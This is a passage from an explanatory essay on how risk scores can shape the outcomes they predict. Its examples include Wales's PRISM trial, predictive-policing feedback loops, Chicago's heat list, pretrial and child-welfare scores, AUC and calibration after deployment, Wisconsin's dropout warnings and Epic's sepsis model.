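The 1% figure appears to come from a difference of 0.011 on a logarithmic scale. Most people have no emergency admissions and a few have many, so Snooks and colleagues took the logarithm of one plus each person's yearly rate before comparing the two phases. In ordinary units, the adjusted increase was 0.005 admissions per person per year on a base of 0.16, or about 3%, which is five extra admissions a year for every 1,000 patients.

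A score could cause the admissions it predicts. An emergency admission is partly a doctor's decision, and a doctor who has just seen a worrying score may admit a patient more readily. Evans, Dale and colleagues (2021) interviewed staff at 18 of the practices for *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice*, and one GP described something similar. The practice had invited some patients in to plan their care, and "we ended up admitting them because we'd seen them and they looked unwell". Snooks and colleagues suggest that the reviews alerted doctors to unmet needs and lowered their threshold for admission. Some of those patients may well have needed admission, in which case the prediction came true because the review showed that they were ill.

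However, practices barely used the PRISM software. Staff logged in 260 times, about eight times per practice, mostly to print a list of high-risk patients. They wanted the list because the Welsh government was paying practices to identify patients at risk of emergency admission, review the top 0.5% and hold at least four meetings a year about them. Practices in the trial did not have to start this work until they had PRISM, so the score and the paid reviews were introduced together, and the trial cannot separate their effects. By the end, only two of the practices interviewed were still using PRISM after sending in their paperwork.

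If the reviews caused the extra admissions, the rise should be clearest among the 0.5% of patients at highest risk, but the results by risk group do not show this pattern.

| Risk group | Patients | Yearly admissions per person, without and with PRISM | Adjusted change | Adjusted change, log scale | Adjusted change in yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 80% | 182,955 | 0.06, 0.07 | +0.002 | +0.006 | +£61 |
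| Next 15% | 34,311 | 0.29, 0.37 | +0.053 | +0.026 | +£137 |
| Next 4.5% | 10,292 | 1.07, 1.05 | −0.035 | +0.061 | +£134 (not significant) |
| Top 0.5% | 1,129 | 3.48, 3.30 | −0.063 | +0.110 | +£908 (not significant) |

In the two highest-risk groups, admissions fell in ordinary units but rose on the log scale. This is possible because taking logarithms reduces the influence of very heavy users. Suppose one patient has no admissions a year and another has eight. If they change to two and four, their average falls from 4 to 3, but the average logarithm of one plus the rate rises from 1.10 to 1.35. In Wales, the heaviest users may similarly have had fewer admissions while more people had one or two. Snooks and colleagues conclude that the increase grew with predicted risk, but this is true only on the log scale.

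Two other results count against the idea that extra attention to high-risk patients drove the rise. First, the number of days with any recorded GP activity in the top group fell from 79 a year to 67, and the fall remained on both scales after adjustment. Second, multiplying the per-patient cost increases by the number of patients shows that nearly nine-tenths of the extra spending was in the two lowest-risk groups, whose members hardly anyone reviewed, and about 6% was in the top 0.5%.

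Evans and colleagues suggest that the tool could still be responsible if time spent on high-risk patients left less for everybody else. That explanation seems doubtful, given how little time practices spent on PRISM. Chance swings in health could also produce part of the pattern. The groups reflect patients' scores at the start of the study, and people who have just had a bad year tend to have a better one next, while some healthy people fall ill. Admissions would then fall among high-risk patients and rise among low-risk patients even without the tool, unless the statistical adjustments fully removed this effect.

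The trial is good evidence that PRISM, introduced this way, did not reduce emergency admissions, but much weaker evidence that the score caused them. The first finding matters on its own because governments were already spending heavily on this approach. England committed £480 million to a similar scheme between 2014 and 2017. Over 95% of practices joined, but the planned national evaluation never took place.

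### A hypothetical case: ECMO after a transplant

Balcarcel and colleagues use an invented example to show how a computed score could help bring about the outcome it predicts, as doctors' pessimism does after cardiac arrest. ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation), a machine that does the work of the lungs, is expensive and can cause serious complications, so a hospital might reasonably decide not to offer it to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model fitted to records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. By 2025, none of the transplant patients in the new records has received ECMO, and a model retrained on those records predicts a 0% chance.

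Suppose that ECMO improves over those five years, until 30 in 100 such patients would survive on it. The hospital's staff cannot learn this from their own transplant patients, because they have not put any of them on the machine. The 9% may also have been wrong from the start. If it came from 4 survivors among 44 patients, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Doctors would eventually see some of these patients survive if they made occasional exceptions to the rule, but if they follow it strictly they never will, and the model can go on looking accurate, for reasons a later section explains. Research on cardiac arrest avoided this problem because doctors in Korea and Italy kept patients on life support when doctors elsewhere would have withdrawn it.

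### How the evidence compares with the warnings

There is fairly good evidence that doctors' pessimism has led to the deaths of some cardiac arrest patients, mainly when doctors withdrew life support within 72 hours or on fewer than two signs of a poor outcome, although confounding leaves the number uncertain. The evidence that computed scores have helped bring about the outcomes they predict is thin, and warnings about them go well beyond the documented cases. Morgenstern and colleagues found that the ICH Score overestimated deaths among patients who received full treatment, but they did not show that the score changed anyone's care. PRISM was tested in a randomised trial, where the possible harm was extra hospital care, not withheld treatment.

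None of these studies documents a case in which a computed score led clinicians to withhold treatment that would have prevented a patient's death. This is only weakly reassuring, because such a death would look like a correct prediction in the records.

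## What happens when the response is a police patrol, detention or an investigation?

A hospital records a patient's death whatever the risk score was, but crime records are less dependable. Victims report most of the burglaries that police know about, while drug sales and uninsured driving usually enter the records only if an officer finds them. A patrol may therefore lower the recorded count by deterring people from offending, and may also raise it by finding offences that nobody would otherwise have recorded. Jailing a defendant or investigating a family also changes both what happens and what officials see.

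### A model of patrols that follow their own records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled the recording effect on its own in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, a police force has one officer and two districts, A and B, and its patrols never deter anyone.

1. Each morning the officer picks a district at random, with odds that match its share of all the incidents on record. If A has 60 of 100 records, the chance of going to A is 60%.
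2. The officer finds a crime there with a fixed probability, which is the district's true crime rate.
3. Any crime the officer finds goes into that district's records. The other district adds nothing, because nobody was there to look.
4. The next morning's odds use the new totals.

Suppose both districts have the same crime rate. Patrols should then be split evenly, but the final split depends on the starting records and early luck. If each district starts with one record, every final split is equally likely. If A starts with 60 records and B with 40, perhaps because police used to patrol A more, A's final share of patrols will be 60% on average, and further patrols don't correct the imbalance.

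The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. New records depend on the crime rate and the number of visits, and visits depend on old records, so the district with more crime gets more records per visit and then more visits. Ensign and colleagues prove that if officers find crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B, all the patrols eventually go to B.

"Eventually" can mean a very long time. The table shows the average path, without random variation, for two districts that start with 100 records each.

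| Patrols so far | B's share of patrols (A 10%, B 11%) | B's share of patrols (A 10%, B 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 59% | 93% |
| Share in proportion to crime | 52% | 67% |

With a gap of one percentage point, the drift is so slow that one officer making one patrol a day would need 274 years to reach the 59% in the table. When B has twice as much crime as A, B's share of patrols passes the proportionate level after about 2,500 patrols and keeps rising. Real systems often discard old records, which speeds up the drift because each new record then counts for more.

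The proposed correction gives each recorded crime less weight in areas that officers visit more often. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to B and 100 go to A. At crime rates of 11% in B and 10% in A, officers record 99 crimes in B and 10 in A, so B appears to have about ten times as much crime. Dividing each count by the chance of a visit gives 99 ÷ 0.9 = 110 for B and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 for A, which restores the true ratio. Survey statisticians use the same weighting when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. Ensign and colleagues get an equivalent result by randomly discarding 90% of the records from B and 10% of those from A.

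Reweighting works only if every district has some chance of a visit. A force that patrols only the 20 highest-ranked districts has no records from the rest to reweight. It also assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they stop twice as many people in one district as in another, the first district's figures will still be too high after reweighting.

Crimes that residents report need no such correction, since people can phone the police from a district without a patrol. Reports also weaken the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues tried their model on two areas of Oakland, California, where proportionate policing would send 56.7% of patrols to the first. When the model used only crimes that police discovered, it ended up sending every patrol there. When reports made up half the data, the share settled at about 60% according to their formula, roughly three points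 too high. This result depends on the optimistic assumption that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate.

### The Oakland simulation

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), the study that made these loops a public issue. It was a simulation, and no Oakland officer followed its forecasts. For every day of 2011, Lum and Isaac ran police records of drug crime through the published algorithm of PredPol, then one of the largest American sellers of crime forecasts. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics.

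Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm picked out the same two areas and would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. The algorithm has only copied a pattern already in the records, so there is no feedback yet.

Lum and Isaac simulated a feedback loop by adding 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent police and including the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for targeted places and other places then widened. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would follow if patrols found extra drug crime, but not whether they do. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) argues that the loop would appear even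 if the map of drug use were wrong. That is correct, but the finding that the targeting was unfair does depend on the map.

### What patrols did in the field

Police in Los Angeles tested the PredPol algorithm in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map made by either the algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random. Each map marked 20 squares, 500 feet on a side, for officers to patrol in their spare time. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found about twice as many arrests in the marked squares on the algorithm's days, but also more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third (8.5%, compared with 14.9%). The racial mix of the people arrested did not differ detectably. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded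 PredPol, so they had a stake in the result.

This trial did not really test the feedback loop, because its algorithm used data on burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. Victims generally report these crimes themselves, so the extra arrests did not affect later forecasts.

Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) offers more direct evidence from an unnamed American jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019, its police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, which moved some of the squares on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old squares in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers saw with similar squares they would have seen without the change.

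Putting a square on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, compared with an average of 9.3. The crime did not seem to move to neighbouring squares. Recorded traffic incidents appeared to rise, though the evidence for this is weak. Arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people, with no detectable fall among Black people.

Calls about gunfire rose too, by about 0.5 per 1,000 squares. PredPol used those calls as an input, so patrols added to the data that directed later patrols. Jabri suggests that people may be more willing to report shots when police are nearby, and that officers may hear shots themselves. But serious crime fell by five or six times as much, and most of those crimes were also inputs. On a simple count, a patrol would have made its square less likely to appear on the next map. Jabri concludes that the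 direction of the feedback loop depends on which crimes go into the forecast.

Nottingham Trent University's (NTU) evaluation of hot-spot patrols in Leicestershire, England, is consistent with this. Recorded drug offences rose by 33% and other crimes fell by 4.7%, though both changes could be due to chance. NTU suggests that officers may have detected a larger share of drug offences.

Researchers running a randomised trial in Philadelphia avoided the problem by using crimes that victims had reported instead of arrests. According to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), marked police cars cut property crime by 31%, or three crimes over three months in three patrolled areas. Violent crime did not change. In districts where officers only heard about the forecasts, violent crime was higher than in the control districts, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department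 database. Both results are weak evidence because the areas were so small and had so few crimes.

So there is good reason to keep drug and traffic offences out of patrol forecasts. The evidence for runaway loops is still mostly theoretical, because none of these field studies followed one system long enough to see whether its patrols kept concentrating in the same places.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

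In late 2013 a Chicago police commander made an unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, and warned him not to commit further crimes. Lum and Isaac recount that McDaniel was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list", officially the Strategic Subjects List.

The first version, issued in March 2013, named 426 people. Its score estimated a person's chance of being killed, not of killing someone. It counted how often the person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, and added more distant links through a shared acquaintance. Police headquarters adjusted the list using its own intelligence and sent it to district commanders.

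*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) found that commanders had almost no guidance on what to do next. Most told officers to visit the people on the list, or approach them if they happened to see them. Nobody mentioned the list in over two-thirds of the management presentations the researchers observed.

Chicago had refused to choose people for the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with others who had similar arrest histories, ages and scores. Over the next year, those on the list were 39% more likely to have some contact with the police. The study found no difference in their likelihood of being shot or killed. However, only 3 of Chicago's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list, so only a very large effect on deaths would have been detectable.

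The only outcome that changed was arrest. People on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this figure is based on nine people on the list and five in the matched group. The police said this was because they searched the list for suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues think the list is more likely to have helped solve shootings than to have provoked them. The records give a date for only five of the nine shootings, and one of those took place before the list existed.

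The study also can't rule out that officers arrested some of the wrong people, because it did not follow the cases to court. The comparison was imperfect too. After matching, people on the list still had higher scores than the comparison group. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but headquarters may have picked people for reasons that the data did not contain. Still, the police account describes how a score could seem right without predicting anything. If detectives look first at people on a list, they will arrest those people more often, even if those people offend no more than anyone else.

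The police disputed the finding that the pilot had not reduced gun violence, according to Upturn (2017), a research group that studied the list's data. Chicago stopped using the list in 2019.

### Scores before trial

American courts use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. A judge who sees a high score may set bail, order supervision or keep the defendant in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use these tools.

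Jail keeps defendants from offending in the community, but it also means nobody sees what they would have done if released, which is called the problem of selective labels. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge detains 40 who behave in a threatening way in court and releases the other 60, of whom 12 reoffend. A score fitted to the released defendants puts the risk at 20% for anyone with that record. The true figure for the whole group could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 40 would have reoffended, to 52%, if all of them would have. As with the cardiac arrest patients in Pittsburgh, that range cannot be narrowed from the records alone.

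Researchers can partly get around this problem by comparing judges. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, and the lenient judge's records include outcomes for some people whom the strict judge would have jailed. Researchers can use a score to select some of the people the lenient judge released and count them as detained, until the detention rate matches the strict judge's. They can then compare the crimes committed by the remaining released defendants with those committed by the people the strict judge released.

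Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They estimated that decisions based on a score could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. That figure comes from a simulation where the score replaces the judge. In real courts, judges see the score but still make the decision, and they may ignore it.

Detention can also affect what people do after they get out, for example by making them lose a job. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2017) found that people detained on minor charges in Harris County, Texas, faced about 30% more new felony charges over the following 18 months than similar people who were released. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) used the chance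 assignment of bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami, and found that detention had no net effect on crime because detained defendants committed fewer offences while their cases were pending and more afterwards. A high score that leads to detention could therefore reduce the crime it predicts before the trial but increase it later.

Scores can also go out of date when courts change how they treat defendants. Koepke and Robinson (2018), in *Danger Ahead*, call the results "zombie predictions" because they reflect the risks of a system that no longer exists. For example, a court might start sending text-message reminders. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, found that reminders and a clearer summons form reduced missed court dates in New York City by 13 to 21%. Suppose 20% of a group used to miss court and reminders bring this down to 16%.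 A score fitted to the old records will still predict 20%, so if the threshold for detention is 18%, the court will jail people whose risk is now below it. Since people in jail can't miss court, their records won't reveal the mistake.

It is hard to tell how much risk scores have changed detention. New Jersey began using one statewide in 2017, when it also largely gave up cash bail. Liu and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention there, but warn that such falls are difficult to separate from wider reforms. California's voters rejected a similar plan, Proposition 25, in 2020. Some courts release defendants under supervision instead of jailing them, and a later section considers whether such help should go to the people with the highest scores.

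### Screening reports of child abuse

Child-protection agencies receive far more reports than they can investigate. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has given its call screeners a score from 1 to 20 to help them choose which reports to investigate. The score mainly estimates the chance that a child will go into foster care within two years.

Foster care placement is a poor measure of harm because it depends on decisions by the agency and the courts. An investigator may recommend removing a child who is in danger, or one who would have been safe at home. If the child is then placed in care, a high score counts as correct in either case. A child whom nobody investigates is unlikely to go into care, however bad things are at home, so a low score will look correct.

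The county's commissioned evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County's Child Welfare Office* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), has this weakness. It found that screeners who had the score became somewhat better at choosing cases that needed further action, but one of the main signs of that need was that the agency's own staff later decided to open a case.

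Hospital records are a better measure because hospitals record a broken arm whether or not a caseworker has visited. Grimon and Mills used them in *Better Together?*, a randomised trial in Colorado that varied whether child-protection workers could see a score when they discussed a report. Hospital admissions for injuries were roughly 30% lower among children whose reports came with a score. Notes from the workers' meetings suggest that having the score left them freer to discuss other details of the allegation, and the reduction does not seem to have come only from investigating the children with the highest scores. This is some of the best evidence that a score used for enforcement can reduce harm, but it comes from one trial, and serious injuries are rare enough that the size of the effect is uncertain.

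*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that following the score alone in Allegheny would have produced a gap of 20% between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children. The workers' actual decisions produced a gap of 9%. The study did not establish which children were in danger, so the smaller gap does not by itself mean that the workers chose better.

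### What the law allows

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess a person's risk of committing a crime. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

The word "solely" narrows the ban, so a tool that combines profiling with evidence of past offences may fall outside it. The Act lists such tools among its high-risk uses and sets requirements for their data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Forecasts about places are generally not banned because they do not assess a person. Even Chicago's list might have been allowed, since the score predicted who would be killed and headquarters revised the names by hand.

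The ban added to the Act in 2026, which took effect on 2 December, covers AI-generated sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It does not cover crime prediction. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act sets the same maximum for breaching its ban on crime prediction.

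In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a leading US case on risk scores in court, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that a judge may consider a score at sentencing but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The court also required a written warning about the score's limitations. The ruling did not settle whether police may use a score to decide whom to watch.

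## Does accuracy after deployment show that a score is helping?

Once a score is in use, checking whether it still predicts well is the easiest test, because staff record the outcomes anyway. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI is mostly about predictive performance. They prove that this check can mislead, because a score can harm patients while its AUC goes up or help them while its AUC goes down.

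### A harmful score with a rising AUC

Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise giving it to fewer people. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. It then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, because it believes the side effects are worth it for them. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the people who benefited most from it.

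Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When the hospital treats everyone, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survive for six months, and the score correctly gives their chances as 70% and 50%. Without treatment, only 30 of the fast group survive that long.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
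| Survivors, fast tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The AUC is the share of all pairs of one survivor and one patient who died in which the survivor had the higher score, with each tie counted as half. At first there are 120 survivors and 80 deaths, or 9,600 pairs. The survivor scored higher in 3,500 of them and the scores tied in 4,600, so the AUC is (3,500 + 2,300) ÷ 9,600, or 0.60. After the change there are 10,000 pairs, with 4,900 correct and 4,200 tied, and the AUC is 0.70. The score ranks patients better because 20 more people died, all in the group with the lower score.

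### What a change in AUC means

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their general result for a simple setting. The score uses one feature with two values, such as fast or slow growth. Before the score was introduced, doctors treated everyone or no one. Afterward, they treat only patients whose score is above a threshold, so the two groups get different care. The mix of patients stays the same. Their definition of self-fulfilling requires only that the AUC does not fall after deployment, so even a score that changed nothing would qualify.

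In this setting only one group's treatment changes. The AUC rises if the gap between the two groups' outcomes widens and falls if it narrows. A wider gap can be good or bad for patients, depending on which group's care changed and whether patients want the predicted outcome.

| Predicted outcome and new policy | Past policy | Whose care changes | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
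| Survival; treat those with the best chance | Treat everyone | Low scorers lose treatment | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival; treat those with the best chance | Treat no one | High scorers gain treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack; treat those at highest risk | Treat everyone | Low scorers lose treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack; treat those at highest risk | Treat no one | High scorers gain treatment | Harm | Benefit |

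The last row shows the effect of a preventive drug. Suppose 100 people have a 30% risk of a heart attack, another 100 have a 10% risk, and nobody takes the drug. Doctors then give it to the high-risk group, which halves their risk. Heart attacks fall from 40 to 25, and the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. If a hospital dropped the score because of its poor AUC and stopped giving the drug, a group like this would have 15 more heart attacks.

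None of this depends on the AUC before deployment, so a high one doesn't rule out harm. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful scores whose AUC rose after deployment, even when the treatment's effect was moderate and similar in both groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

Few hospitals could apply the table directly, because doctors seldom treat everyone or no one. If they were already treating half of each group, the new policy would take treatment away from some patients and give it to others. A higher AUC could then come from harm in one group, benefit in the other, or both. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for reviewing scores that hospitals deployed without a proper test, and recommend a cluster-randomised trial for new scores.

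### What calibration adds

A calibration check does reveal the problem in the radiotherapy case, because the score predicts that 50% of patients with fast tumours will survive and only 30% do. Under the simple assumptions, the check also shows that the change in treatment lowered survival. The score was right about the old policy, so any gap between predicted and observed survival must come from that change. In practice, an auditor would face the same ambiguity as with EuroSCORE.

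A second theorem covers scores that stay calibrated. If a score was calibrated on the historical data, it will also be calibrated after deployment only if, for each value x of the feature, at least one of these is true:

- the treatment policy for people with X = x has not changed;
- the treatment makes no difference to them, so that P(Y(1)=1 | X=x) = P(Y(0)=1 | X=x).

A score is calibrated if it equals the actual risk in each group. If it is calibrated both before and after deployment, the risk has not changed, so any change in treatment had no effect on the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a score is not useful for treatment decisions.

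That conclusion is a little too strong, because the theorem covers only the predicted outcome. Suppose patients with slow tumours have a 70% chance of survival with or without radiotherapy. If the hospital had instead used the score to stop giving them radiotherapy, overall survival would have stayed at 60% and the score would have stayed calibrated. But 100 people would have avoided the side effects, which was the reason for cutting back.

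The theorem also compares deployment with the data used to fit the score, which may not reflect the care that patients were getting just before deployment. In the invented lung disease case, the score was fitted to old records in which treatment was withheld, and the hospital returned to that policy when it used the score. The score was therefore calibrated in both periods, although 30 more patients in every 100 died. Similarly, a model retrained after years of withholding ECMO can keep making accurate predictions because nobody departs from the policy in its data.

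When a model uses more than one feature, good and bad effects can cancel out. Suppose everyone with a score of 30% starts a treatment that lowers the risk to 20% for half of them and raises it to 40% for the rest. Thirty in 100 still have the outcome, so the score still looks well calibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such cases to future work, along with harm to subgroups that the model's features do not identify, and past policies that varied between patients. Calibration is also never exact in real data, so a small effect could easily go unnoticed.

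### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's schools used a score that ranked pupils well but had no clearly detectable effect on graduation. The state launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012 to estimate each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 pupils from their eighth-grade scores, at age 13 or 14, to the end of high school. The score's AUC was 0.80. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils.

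A high-risk label should make its own prediction less likely to come true, since the state advised schools to help those pupils first. To find out whether it did, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. A pupil was labelled high-risk if their score plus a margin of error, nearly always three points, was below 78.5. With a three-point margin, a pupil who scored 75.4 was labelled high-risk and one who scored 75.6 was labelled moderate-risk. Their prospects were almost the same, so near the cut-off it is almost as if the labels were assigned at random.

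Among 1,888 pupils close to that line, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Being labeled moderate rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1), based on 2,746 pupils. Both intervals include zero, but they also include effects that would matter a great deal. Five points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The study therefore doesn't show that the warnings failed, only that they could have had an AUC of 0.80 whether or not they worked.

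The estimates cover only pupils near the cut-offs, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. Pupils with much lower scores may have gained more. Schools could also set their own threshold, according to the education department's guide, Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, and any that did would blur the comparison at 78.5.

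The scores were also poorly calibrated. They consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating, as they would if the warnings had worked, but the errors were too large for that to be the main reason. About 80% of White pupils with scores around 35 graduated on time, as did about 80% of non-White pupils with scores around 60. A label worth about five points cannot explain gaps of 45 and 20 points. These figures also mean that a school that started with the lowest scores would reach White pupils before non-White pupils who were just as likely to drop out, a problem that the overall AUC does not show.

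Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and money to turn a warning into effective help. They cite a randomised trial in 73 Midwestern schools, where another early warning system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but did not change suspensions or low grades. Liu and colleagues report better results from a six-year trial at Georgia State University, where advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. That trial tested the advising along with the data, whereas Wisconsin let each school decide how to respond to a score.

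A more accurate score might not have helped much. Perdomo and colleagues built one model with all the available features and another that used only facts about the school and district. Each model identified the 11% of pupils at highest risk, and 61% of the full model's group graduated on time, compared with 68% of the simpler model's group. They argue that helping either group would raise the state's graduation rate by the same amount. This assumes that the help would raise both groups' graduation rates by the same number of percentage points, which is plausible but untested.

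Wisconsin DPI withdrew the scores in October 2023. It told districts it was pausing the system while it looked for data tools that met the current needs of staff and students.

### The Epic sepsis model

A score can also look accurate because it reflects what staff already know. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model calculated a new score every 20 minutes from the patient's record, including any antibiotics. Doctors who suspect sepsis often order antibiotics and blood cultures before the patient meets the formal definition. Those orders enter the record, so a model that uses them can produce a higher score because a doctor already suspects sepsis. Researchers call this *label leakage*.

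Suppose doctors order blood cultures for 10 patients out of 100. Eight of the 10 develop sepsis, as do two of the other 90. A model that gave a high score only to patients with a culture order would have an AUC of 0.89, but the doctors would learn nothing new from it.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the Epic model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They took the highest score from each stay and varied how much of the stay they counted. Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis).

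| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors began to act, the model ranked patients no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of those orders came before the patient met the definition, so even in the middle row, the model gets credit for many cases that doctors had already noticed.

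Leakage does not account for the whole fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. Predicting earlier is also harder because the record holds less information. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15, so more than half of that drop may have come from the harder task. Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered the AUC, because a patient whose treatment began after three hours had far fewer chances to get a high score than someone who spent a week in hospital without sepsis.

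Other tests of the first version gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. An influential early test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. According to Liu and colleagues, the model in that study missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

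This low AUC seems unlikely to be a sign of success. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest it could be, if alerts led to treatment that prevented the outcome, but Kamran and colleagues point out that the 2021 study left out stays in which the model could trigger alerts. They also cite research in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when the hospital used the model. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) reports a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in 2023.

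Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (2024). One before-and-after study, by Cull and colleagues, found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after alerts began. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) considers this weak evidence. Cull's study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff watching for sepsis may record more mild cases. That would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if the alerts saved nobody.

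In 2022 Epic released a much better second version, which hospitals can train on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90. False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

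The alerts could still have affected the outcome data. To count as sepsis in this study, a case needed both a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both for a patient with failing organs but no infection, and the false alarm would then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the AUC. They are somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals switched to the new version. But the hospitals had been using alerts from the first version until then, so the earlier rates could have been inflated too.

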